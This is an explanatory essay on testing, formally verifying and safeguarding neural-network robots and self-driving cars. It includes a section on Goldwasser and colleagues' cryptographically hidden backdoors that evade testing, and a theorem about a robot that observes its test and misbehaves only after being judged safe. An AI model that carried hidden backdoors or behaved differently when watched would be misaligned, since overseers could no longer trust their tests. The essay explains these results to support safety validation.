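Directed searches sometimes find failures that people would not expect. Kohli and colleagues describe learned agents that matched people, on average, at finding a goal in simulated mazes. A search found mazes in which the agents nearly always failed, and the agents kept failing even after the researchers removed many of the walls. Random sampling almost never produced such mazes.

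### Turning a failure into a repair

A failure is most useful to engineers when it reveals a rule that covers many other failures. O'Brien and colleagues found such a rule for their simulated robot, which had collided with an obstacle in 5.47% of runs. Every collision happened when the robot's goal was at least 38.47 inches away. They added a safety function that capped the goal distance at 37.97 inches before the network received it.

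In 100,000 new runs, the collision rate fell by a factor of about 700, to 0.007%. The robot also reached its original goal more often, in 95.19% of runs, up from 90.35%, because it now waited for the obstacle to pass before moving as far forward as it could.

This case was unusually easy. Three numbers described each scene, and all the collisions lay beyond one simple boundary. Random tests found more than 5,000 collisions, so the researchers didn't need a directed search. If the fault had appeared only once in 100,000 runs, they would have had about one example, which is too few to show a pattern.

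### Estimating how often failures happen

A directed search makes failures common, so counting them does not give the failure probability. *Importance sampling* corrects for this. The tester simulates scenes from an altered distribution q instead of the operating distribution p, and weights each failure by p(x)/q(x), where x is the scene. If the altered distribution makes a scene 1,000 times as common, a failure in that scene counts as a thousandth of a failure.

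If the true failure probability is one in a million, estimating it with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, and therefore about 100 million ordinary runs.

Now suppose the altered distribution makes failures happen in a tenth of runs and every failure has the same weight, 10^−6 ÷ 0.1 = 10^−5. After n runs, the relative error is

√(0.9 ÷ (0.1 × n)) = √(9/n),

which is 10% when n is 900. Those 900 runs contain about 90 failures, and the estimate is (90/900) × 10^−5, or one in a million.

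*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) explains that constructing the perfect distribution, which would give equal weights, would require knowing the failure probability in advance. Learning a good approximation takes many examples of failure.

A more serious danger is that the altered distribution leaves out a kind of failure. Suppose cars cutting in cause two failures per 10 million runs, and pedestrians stepping out from behind vans cause eight. A tester who concentrates on cut-ins and never simulates the pedestrians will estimate two failures per 10 million, with an apparent error of 10%, when the true rate is five times as high. More runs from the same distribution will shrink the apparent error but won't correct the estimate.

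The estimate is correct on average as long as every possible failure has some chance of appearing, but that chance can be too small for the tests to be likely to include the failure. If the altered distribution makes the pedestrian failures a thousand times rarer than they really are, 900 runs have less than a one-in-a-million chance of including one. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) describes this as a problem of finding the most likely scenario in every separate region of failure, which is hard when testers cannot see inside the system.

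Testers can add ordinary random runs to catch the kinds of failure that a directed search misses. But by the rule of three, they need 3 million of these runs without a new kind of failure to show that the missed kinds together occur less than once in a million runs. The directed search greatly reduces the number of runs needed only for failures that its altered distribution already covers.

### Traffic that provokes crashes

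Feng, Sun and colleagues used importance sampling to test automated cars (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, 2023). They trained the simulated traffic to drive normally most of the time and occasionally make a dangerous move. Few moments in ordinary driving can lead to a crash, so they trained only on those, leaving out 99.78% of the time steps in the basic highway experiment.

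Ordinary simulation would need about 190 million runs of 400 metres to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. Simulation with the trained traffic needed 91,000 runs. Crashes happened in 0.32% of those runs, compared with one in 6.3 million ordinary runs, so the estimate counted each one, on average, as about one twenty-thousandth of a crash.

Feng and colleagues checked the estimate against 234 million ordinary runs, and the two agreed well. At that crash rate, however, the ordinary runs contained only about 37 crashes, so the check could confirm the total only to within about 25%. A rare type of crash could easily have been missing from both sets of runs. The researchers also tried a different training method, which caused more and more crashes during training but produced an estimate that was too low.

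The researchers then tested a real car on two tracks with virtual traffic around it. The directed search needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, while ordinary testing would have needed more than 20 million on each. That many runs would be impractical, so the track results could not be checked against ordinary testing.

The estimate also depends on the model of ordinary traffic used to calculate the weights. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of such crashes will be about half what it should be. The experiments varied the roads and the movements of other vehicles but not conditions such as the weather, so their crash rates do not include crashes caused by a car failing to recognise cones in the rain.

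A simulator's inaccuracies matter less when testers only want to find failures, because they can recreate a suspicious scene on a test track. They still have to decide whether the failure is important. Feng and colleagues used traffic trained only to cause crashes, and in one of the crashes three vehicles boxed the car in. Few human drivers could have escaped either, and real traffic may never behave this way.

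### Robot arms, trucks and generated streets

Researchers now use directed searches to deliberately make robot arms fail, a practice often called *red-teaming*. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) searches for small changes to an object's shape that make a robot fail at grasping, insertion or opening a drawer. For grasping, the search reached severe failures in fewer steps when a vision-language model chose which parts of the object to deform than when people did. Letting a model choose goes a little further than Majumdar and colleagues' program, which predicted the effects of conditions that people had picked. *RedVLA* (2026) extends physical red-teaming to vision-language-action models.

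Searches also work on commercial driving software, which fails much less often than the simple driver models used in many experiments. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a study supported by the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, used adaptive stress testing and a second search method to find failures. It then reduced the failures to a few patterns, which caused collisions again in the same scenes and in similar ones. According to the paper, searches can still overfit to the scenes they train on or keep finding the same kind of failure.

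Newer simulators generate the camera images with a neural network, which predicts the next images from recent ones and the car's planned movement. The driving software responds to the predicted images, and the cycle repeats. *ZYT-World* (2026) argues that testers must also be able to edit the roads, traffic and lights to create rare situations. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) can generate seven matching camera views for up to 45 seconds, and Xiaomi uses the model to test its own driving software.

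These generators learn from recorded drives, so they are probably least reliable in the rare scenes that testers most want. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that steering a generator towards dangerous scenes may produce only a narrow set of edge cases. It finds no standard way to measure how realistic the scenes are or how many kinds of rare event they cover.

Some of the tests also seem to be small. *OpenLongTail* (2026) reports collision rates of 12.5% at complex intersections and zero in work zones for some versions of a driving model. A rate of 12.5% could mean one collision in eight scenes. If there were also only eight work-zone scenes, zero collisions would be compatible with a true collision rate as high as 31%.

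### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are far more common than crashes, so researchers also use them to estimate crash rates. They rely on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) describes two approaches: recording the worst moment in each period of driving, or recording every moment beyond some threshold. In the threshold approach, the share of near misses that go at least a distance y beyond the threshold is

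(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

Suppose a near miss means coming within 1 metre of something, and 1 metre equals 9.2σ. If ξ is 0, about one near miss in 10,000 is a collision. That proportion rises to one in 680 if ξ is 0.1, and falls to one in 90 billion if ξ is −0.1. An error of 0.1 in ξ is normal with only 100 near misses. Adjusting σ to suit each value of ξ narrows the range, but it still runs from about one in 1,100 to one in 70 million.

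Researchers have nevertheless used the method. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes a study that estimated crash risk on roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles from data recorded by automated vehicles. Others have used the method to estimate how often an automatic braking system intervenes when it shouldn't, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025).

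The method works best when crashes are more extreme versions of near misses, as when a car regularly brakes a little late. Classification errors may not follow this pattern, because a car that fails to recognise one pedestrian in a million may pass all the others at a comfortable distance, leaving no near misses from which to predict the crash. Like the rule of three, the standard theory assumes independent events from the same distribution, as *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) states.

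### When the search finds nothing

Unlike random testing, a directed search that finds no failure gives no upper limit on the failure rate, because its runs do not come from the operating distribution and nobody knows what it missed. In the taxiing study, a tester who only pushed the aircraft steadily left at the 0.035 limit would have found no failure, although one existed. Kohli and colleagues warn that adversarial testing often leads people to overestimate how well a network meets its requirements. Engineers can try several different searches, but only a proof can establish that a defined set of inputs contains no failure.

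## Can mathematical proof replace testing?

*Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated property for every input in a defined set. The set can be infinite, because the proof covers whole ranges of inputs rather than one input at a time.

### A proof in five calculations

Consider a small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which can be any number from 0.4 to 0.6. Its output is

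y = 0.05 + ReLU(x₁ − 0.4) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

where ReLU again replaces negative numbers with zero. An engineer wants to prove that y is always above zero.

*Interval arithmetic* works out the range of each part in turn. Since x₁ − 0.4 lies between 0 and 0.2, so does the first ReLU. The expression x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the second ReLU also lies between 0 and 0.2. In the worst combination, y is 0.05 + 0 − 0.2, so

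y ≥ −0.15.

This is true but too weak to prove the property. It combines the lowest value of the first ReLU, which requires x₁ = 0.4, with the highest value of the second, which requires x₁ = 0.6, so no single input can produce both.

The engineer can reduce this error by splitting the range of x₁ into five slices, each 0.04 wide. In the middle slice, x₁ runs from 0.48 to 0.52, so the first ReLU is at least 0.08 and the second is at most 0.12. So y is at least 0.05 + 0.08 − 0.12 = 0.01. The other four slices give the same bound, so five short calculations prove the property for infinitely many inputs.

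Slicing soon takes too much computation as the number of inputs grows. If each of d inputs has to be cut into five slices, there are 5^d boxes to check, which is 25 for two inputs, almost 10 million for ten, and about 10^548 for a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit.

### Branching on neurons

Most current tools save work by splitting the neurons instead of the inputs. In the example, x₁ is never below 0.4, so the first ReLU always equals x₁ − 0.4. The second can be on or off. Over the whole range, it never rises above the straight line 0.5 × (x₁ + x₂ − 0.8), and putting this line in its place gives

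y ≥ 0.05 + 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ ≥ −0.05.

This bound is better than −0.15 because it accounts for x₁ appearing in both terms, but it is still too low. The tool therefore considers two cases. If the second ReLU is off, y = x₁ − 0.35. If it is on, y = 0.65 − x₂. In both cases y is at least 0.05, which proves the property, and 0.05 is the exact minimum.

This method is called *branch and bound*. The tool calculates a bound for each case. If the bound proves the property, the tool moves on to the next case; otherwise, it splits another neuron. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the best tools now combine branch and bound with straight-line bounds calculated on graphics processors.

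Each split can double the number of cases. A network with 300 neurons could in principle need 2^300, or about 10^90.

### Why some proofs will probably always be slow

Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. But a method that always quickly found a counterexample, or ruled one out, could also be used to solve a large family of other hard problems quickly. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

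A neural network can encode a logic puzzle. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) equals 1 when x₁ or x₂ is true and 0 when neither is. An engineer can combine such expressions into a network whose output can reach 1 only if the puzzle has a solution. Proving that the output stays below 1 then means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

NP-completeness is about the hardest cases, and many real cases are much easier. The 2025 competition included 100 networks built from logic puzzles with up to 100 variables each, and three tools solved all of them.

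### Proofs about aircraft that avoid collisions

Katz and colleagues tried their method on ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. An early version used a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. As a possible replacement for the table, engineers trained 45 small networks that together needed less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The network then scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

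The table shows what the researchers tried to prove and how often they succeeded.

| Property | Networks checked | Proved | Counterexample found | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores well when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option in similar conditions | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| The network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead (two versions, 42 networks each) | 84 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
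| Six further properties, each for one network | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours in total, and one proof in the last row took 50 hours. The method split far fewer neurons than the worst case would require. Katz and colleagues did not claim complete certainty, because their program used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers.

The 35 counterexamples revealed a fault in the property, because the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so an aircraft that was already turning might keep turning even though the other one was far away. The counterexample in the last row was a real disagreement with the original table, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining.

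Verification tools have become much faster since then. In 2025, three of them settled all 186 of the competition's ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem.

### How large a network can the tools handle?

The most successful tool in the 2025 competition was α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois. The table gives its results on some of the problems closest to robotics and computer vision.

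| Network | Weights | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Taxiing aircraft, with an image generator | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Indoor objects seen from a moving camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
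| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 problems, or about 95%. This figure is weak evidence about robots, because 1,080 of the problems concern two tiny networks that classify sentences. α,β-CROWN solved 92% of the other problems.

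The number of weights is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow a change to only one pixel, which can switch few neurons on or off. The vision transformers have about two thousand times fewer weights but were much harder, partly because they use operations more complicated than ReLU. The developers of α,β-CROWN supplied the transformer and CIFAR-100 problems and left out images that a simpler method could handle. The tool would probably succeed more often on unfiltered images from the same collections.

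The traffic-sign results are the most discouraging for driving. They cover only nine photographs, each with five limits on how much the image could change, and the tool could not prove any of the 45 cases. In 43 of them, it found an altered image that the network misclassified. VNN-COMP scheduled its next competition for July 2026, so newer tools may already do better.

Verification programs can have bugs too. The competition included 50 problems in which the designers had hidden counterexamples. The tools CORA and NeuralSAT reported proofs for 18 and 12 of these problems, respectively. When the organisers allowed for a rounding error of one in a million, they counted these proofs as wrong. Rounding also made some counterexamples break a property on one computer but not on another, so a proof should allow for the arithmetic of the computer that will control the robot. Kaulen and colleagues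 hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### A guarantee from random noise

*Randomised smoothing* gives a weaker guarantee but works for networks of any size, because it only needs to run them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) set out the method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and returns the category that the network chooses most often. If the network would choose that category for a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above one half, the answer cannot change for any alteration smaller than

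R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ used earlier. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers. This is also the earlier formula for the distance to a flat boundary. A flat boundary is the worst case here, since moving the image towards it raises the share of errors as fast as possible.

The program has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee is only probabilistic. By the rule of three, if the network puts all 1,000 noisy copies in the same category, p is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, and R is about 2.7σ. If it does so for 100,000 copies, R rises only to about 4σ.

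Suppose σ is 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot of noise. Even with 100,000 copies, R is then only about 2. An alteration of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a colour image, would change each one by about 1.3 brightness levels out of 255. If an attacker concentrated it instead, it could change only four numbers from black to white, little more than one pixel, so the guarantee would not cover a sticker. In experiments on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of photographs with R at 0.5, a quarter of the R in this example.

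The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the robot has to classify many noisy copies of every frame. At ten frames a second and 1,000 copies per frame, the network has to run 10,000 times a second.

### Nobody can write a formula for a pedestrian

The ACAS Xu engineers could describe an aircraft "directly ahead" as a range of distances and angles. But to prove that a car recognises every pedestrian, an engineer would need a complete definition of a pedestrian, which training does not require. A formula that applied this definition to images would be a perfect pedestrian detector.

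Most proofs about image classifiers therefore start with a photograph that a person has already labelled. To guard against adversarial examples, they show that the classifier gives every image within a small distance of the photograph the same category. A thousand such proofs cover infinitely many images, but only a thousand scenes. The next frame from a moving car's camera will usually differ from every one of those photographs by far more than one brightness level per pixel, so none of the proofs will apply to it.

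A robot could instead try to prove that its answer is stable for each new frame. The CIFAR-100 problems had a time limit of 100 seconds for each small photograph, which is a thousand times the interval between frames for a camera running at ten frames a second. Even a faster tool would prove only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. The network might classify as "road" every image close to one that shows a person lying on the road, and the proof would still succeed.

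Researchers can write proofs about changes that robots actually meet, instead of changes to pixels. The indoor-object problems in the competition cover small camera movements, such as sliding the camera by up to a hundredth of a millimetre either way or turning it by up to 0.00025 degrees. At that scale, covering 10 centimetres of movement in one direction would take about 5,000 proofs. Covering one degree of rotation as well would take 2,000 proofs for each range of positions, or 10 million in all. The movements that stopped robot arms in the tests described earlier were much larger.

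Another approach puts an image generator in front of the controller. In the competition's taxiing problems, the generator produces the view from an aircraft's camera from four numbers: the distance from the centreline, the heading, and two numbers for other variation in the scene. A tool can then treat the generator and controller as one network with only four inputs. The task in each problem was to determine whether the controller's output stayed close to that of a simpler formula, which is a step towards a proof about the aircraft's path. Six of the seven tools settled all 60 problems.

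This is probably the most promising way to prove things about vision, because the four numbers describe a real situation instead of noise on one photograph. But the proof covers only the images that the generator can draw. If the generator never draws a skid mark or a hangar's shadow, the proof does not show how the controller would respond to one. Someone still has to test the generator against a sample of real images.

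### From a proved network to a moving robot

A proof about a single output does not show where the robot will end up. The ACAS Xu networks had many of the properties that Katz and colleagues set out to prove, but *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) followed the networks through whole encounters and found collisions.

To prove a property of a closed loop, a tool starts with a range of positions and speeds and calculates every command the network could give. It then uses the equations of motion to calculate every state the robot could reach by the next step, and repeats. Each calculation overestimates the range slightly, and the excess carries over into the next step. If the range grew by 10% too much at every step, it would be 117 times too wide after 50 steps.

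*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools handled 12 problems of this kind. In one problem, a car controlled by a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons follows another car on a straight road. The car in front starts to brake when it is roughly 80 to 100 metres ahead. One of the tools, CORA, took about three seconds to prove that the following car would keep a safe distance for five seconds after the braking began.

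That controller receives the exact distance and speeds. A real car would first have to detect the vehicle in front, and the proof does not cover a missed detection. None of the controllers in the 12 problems takes camera images as input.

Several results depended on narrow assumptions:

- In a collision-avoidance problem, an aircraft descends towards another that is about 130 feet below it. At 22.5 feet a second, CORA proved that the aircraft would stay apart for ten seconds if the pilot always responded with middling acceleration. If the pilot always chose the most dangerous acceleration allowed, it found a violation. Over all eight versions of the problem, it proved three safe and found violations in five.
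- For a cart balancing a pole, CORA succeeded only after its developers reduced each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, which left less than 3% of the original starting conditions.
- For a spacecraft approaching a dock, every simulation looked stable, but the calculated range of states grew so large over 40 seconds that CORA could prove nothing.

Engineers can train neural networks in ways that make proofs about them easier. In a problem where a small robot drives around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a normally trained controller, but 2.3 seconds to verify one of the same size trained on ranges of states instead of single points. Such training may help more than faster tools, but this example covers only a controller with four inputs.

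### Robots that no general method can check

Some results in theoretical computer science seem to rule out verification. Rice's theorem states that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. In *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) proved a similar theorem for robots.

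Their argument relies on the *halting problem*. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose we want to prove that a robot never hits anyone. An engineer could build a robot that stands still while it runs another program in the background, and starts driving dangerously if that program ever stops. The robot is safe only if the background program runs forever, so a method that could judge every such robot would also solve the halting problem.

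The theorem applies only under three conditions. The robot must be able to run any computation, either by itself or through a remote computer. Engineers must be able to combine its program with one that leaves the robot idle. Finally, behaviour that violates the property must still violate it if the robot first stands still for a while.

A second theorem covers testers who can both read the robot's program and watch it work. The robot can follow the test and determine the verdict. After the tester finishes, it misbehaves if the verdict was "safe" and behaves well if it was "unsafe". This works even for robots that cannot run every computation, provided the tester stops after a finite time and reaches the same verdict whichever test they choose.

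Neither theorem shows that any particular robot is impossible to verify. A classifier with fixed weights performs the same finite list of calculations for every image, and Katz and colleagues' method would eventually prove or disprove any property it can express about such a ReLU network. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen note that their general problem becomes decidable when machines with a finite number of states can describe both the robot and the property. The practical obstacle for a camera network is the size of the calculation.

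They also conclude that the theorems rule out "ethical governors", programs meant to stop a robot from acting unethically. This seems too strong. The theorems rule out a program that judges every robot perfectly, but a governor doesn't need perfect judgment if it is allowed to block some harmless actions. Their other conclusion, that engineers should design robots from the start so that a proof is possible, is more convincing.

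### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a different kind of limit in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagine a dishonest company that trains a network for a customer and hides a *backdoor* in it. The network works normally, but anyone with a secret key can change its answer for any input by altering that input slightly.

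One version of the backdoor uses digital signatures, the codes that computers use to check who sent a message. The company adds a part to the network that looks for a valid signature in the fine detail of the input and changes the answer if it finds one. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. If a random input had one chance in 2^128 of containing a valid signature, a tester who tried a trillion inputs a second for the age of the universe would have about one chance in a billion of finding one.

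A tester who could read the weights might notice the extra part. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore described a second version, for certain simpler kinds of network, that stays hidden even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. Both versions rely on standard assumptions that some mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve.

The result does not show that ordinary training creates such backdoors, or that accidental errors in a network without one are equally well hidden. The backdoor's trigger is hard to find because someone used cryptography to hide it, whereas the trigger for an accidental shortcut, such as an orange shirt, can appear on any street.

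The theorem implies that, for some networks without backdoors, no efficient tool can prove that small changes to an image will leave its category unchanged. Such a proof would also show that no backdoor could change the category. An efficient tool that could supply it would therefore distinguish the network from its backdoored version, which the theorem rules out. A customer whose tool fails cannot tell whether the network has a backdoor or is merely hard to verify.

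## How can a robot be made safe enough when its errors cannot all be found?

Testing, search and proof all miss some errors, so developers also try to stop those errors from hurting anyone. They can keep the robot away from conditions it handles badly, let a simpler program override the network, limit speed and force, check for unfamiliar inputs, add a second sensor or network, or have the robot signal a person for help. Several of these protections depend on the same network whose errors they are meant to catch.

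### Keeping the robot out of difficult conditions

Narrowing a robot's operational design domain removes hazards even if nobody understands the network's errors. In the earlier invented example, the classifier's failure probability was about 0.9% in the rainier city. If the robots stop working whenever it rains, that probability falls to the dry-weather rate of 0.1%.

But the robots have to detect rain to avoid it. If they mistakenly work through a tenth of it, the failure probability is about 0.2%, and more than half of the remaining errors happen in the rain.

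Koopman and Widen point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that engineers have traditionally relied on human operators to keep machines within their limits. A pilot, for example, may decide not to fly in extreme weather. A driverless car has to enforce its own limits. It must not start a trip outside the conditions it was designed for, and it must respond safely if conditions change on the way, such as in a sudden downpour when the forecast was sunny. Koopman and Widen consider it harder for a car to recognise that it has left those conditions than to stop safely afterwards. Restrictions also cover only the hazards that someone thought to list.

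### A simple controller that can overrule the network

Engineers can let a learned controller drive while a short, hand-written program checks its commands. Suppose a car travels at 13 metres a second (about 30 mph), takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. To stop, it needs

13 × 0.5 + 13² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 21 metres.

The program brakes if the nearest obstacle ahead is closer than this distance plus a margin. Engineers can read such a program and perhaps prove it correct, however complicated the network is. Waymo's separate layer for checking trajectories has a similar purpose, though the company has published little about how well it works on its own.

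A proof about the program assumes that the distance it is given to the obstacle is correct. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the program lets the car drive on. The program therefore works best with a sensor that measures distance without having to recognise the object, such as lidar.

The program also gives no protection if engineers switch it off. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, list the disabling of the manufacturer's automatic emergency braking as one of the technical causes of the Uber crash in Tempe.

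Stopping can be dangerous too. In another crash that Koopman and Widen describe, a robotaxi turned across oncoming traffic because it expected a speeding car to slow down and turn off the road. When the other car went straight, the robotaxi made an emergency stop in its lane, and the two cars collided. Stopped robotaxis have also obstructed emergency crews. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of interference by robotaxis, although Koopman and Widen note that nobody has definitively linked any of them to an injury.

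### Limits on speed and force

Slowing a robot down makes collisions rarer and gentler. Suppose a mobile robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes, losing 2 metres per second of speed each second. If it is moving at 2 metres per second, it travels 1.4 metres before stopping. At half a metre per second, it travels 16 centimetres and has a sixteenth of the kinetic energy when it starts to brake.

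A permanent limit, such as a fence, works even if the robot's classifier is wrong, and so does a sensor that reacts to any object. A limit that applies only when the robot recognises a person fails when the robot overlooks someone. CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a trade association's summary of European rules, describes a requirement that mobile robots stay within a defined working area, using physical borders or obstacle detection.

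Even a slow robot can injure someone if it holds a sharp tool or traps the person against something solid, as happened at the vegetable-packing plant in South Korea. Speed limits also cost money. A robot moving at a quarter of its normal speed may take up to four times as long on each job, so its owner has a reason to raise the limit.

### Monitors that watch for unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor checks inputs while the robot works and raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data. The robot can then slow down, stop or ask for help.

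False alarms are the main practical difficulty with using a monitor to catch a classifier's errors. Suppose a classifier gets one image in 10,000 wrong, and a monitor catches 90% of these errors but also raises an alarm on 1% of the other images. Over a million images, the monitor cuts undetected errors from 100 to 10 but raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. A robot that processes ten images a second would get a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

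Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more errors. They can also make the robot wait for several alarms in a row before it reacts, but this uses up time it may need for braking. Uber's engineers added a one-second wait because of false alarms.

A monitor can also miss an error because nothing in the image looks unfamiliar. Koopman and Widen give the example of yellow tape around an emergency scene. A network may correctly recognise the tape as thin plastic that cannot damage the car, without having learned that it means "keep out". Robotaxis have driven through such tape and dragged it down the street.

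### Two channels that fail together

Engineers often add a second *channel*, a sensor or program that does the same job separately. Suppose each of two channels misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and the robot brakes if either detects the person. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same pedestrian with probability

0.0001 × 0.0001 = 10^−8,

or once in 100 million. If 1% of each channel's misses have a cause that also defeats the other channel, the probability is about

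0.0001 × 0.01 = 10^−6,

or once in a million, which is 100 times as often. A third channel would hardly help if the same causes defeated it too.

Extra channels also cause more false alarms. If each channel brakes unnecessarily once in 1,000 occasions, the pair does so about once in 500. Engineers can instead use three channels and follow the majority, but then two channels failing together can cause an error.

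In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, working separately, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests.

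In 1984, the researchers then ran a million new tests on every program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one of the California programs failed on all of those too. If the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same test.

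Some of the programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the two possible arrangements. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

The programs were small, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and were mostly written by people with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that they are useless. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of describing it inaccurately. Butler and Finelli (1991) report in *The Infeasibility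 of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that other researchers' experiments confirmed the main result.

Butler and Finelli object that testers cannot establish that two versions of a very reliable system fail independently. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if joint failures actually happened once in 10 million hours, testers could run the system for 100 years and still have about a 92% chance of seeing none. They might then wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. Measuring the rate of joint failures directly takes about as much testing as measuring the reliability of the whole system, so adding a second version does not avoid that testing as intended.

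Two neural networks may share far more than 1% of their errors. In the comparison of networks and people described earlier, two networks that were each right 90% of the time would have shared 74% of their errors. If that share also applied to networks that each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, a second network would prevent only about a quarter of the misses. Camera and lidar channels are more likely to fail for different reasons, but heavy rain can affect both, and their outputs may pass through the same tracking software.

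Identical robots provide no redundancy for one another, because they share every error in the software. Suppose 1,000 human drivers each have a 1% chance of mishandling a power cut. If their errors are independent, about ten of them will usually do so. If 1,000 identical cars have a 1% chance of a fault that affects them all, the average number of failures is also ten, but either every car fails or none does. Koopman and Widen warn that a bad software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company could withdraw it.

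### Asking a person for help

Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants to help cars with situations they cannot interpret. Koopman argues that most robotaxi services could not currently operate without them, and that four conditions have to hold for this to be safe:

1. The car has to know when to ask. Learned systems tend to be over-confident in edge cases, so the car may carry on without asking.
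2. The assistant has to understand the situation. A live picture may not show that the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back, or whether a pedestrian on the ground tripped or was hit.
3. The assistant needs enough time and control to solve the problem. Understanding a complex scene can take tens of seconds, and company policy may forbid moving the car remotely.
4. The assistant's own mistakes have to be rare, because the car usually cannot correct them. If it asks whether a light is red and gets the wrong answer, it may drive through.

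Each condition can fail separately. Suppose, using invented figures, that the car asks for help in 90% of the cases where it should. The assistant understands the scene in 95% of those cases, has enough time and control in 95% of the ones understood, and makes the right decision in 98% of the cases that remain. Remote help then works in about 80% of the cases that need it. The car that passed a school bus in Austin did ask for help, but the resulting decision was wrong.

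There may also be too few assistants in an emergency. Suppose each of 1,000 cars asks for help once every two hours, and each request takes a minute. On average, about eight assistants are busy, so a staff of 15 should usually be enough. But if a power cut makes all 1,000 cars ask at once, they need over an hour to answer them all. Koopman recommends planning for such surges, including those after earthquakes and hurricanes.

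### Arguing from incomplete evidence

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a claim that nobody can test directly into smaller, testable ones.

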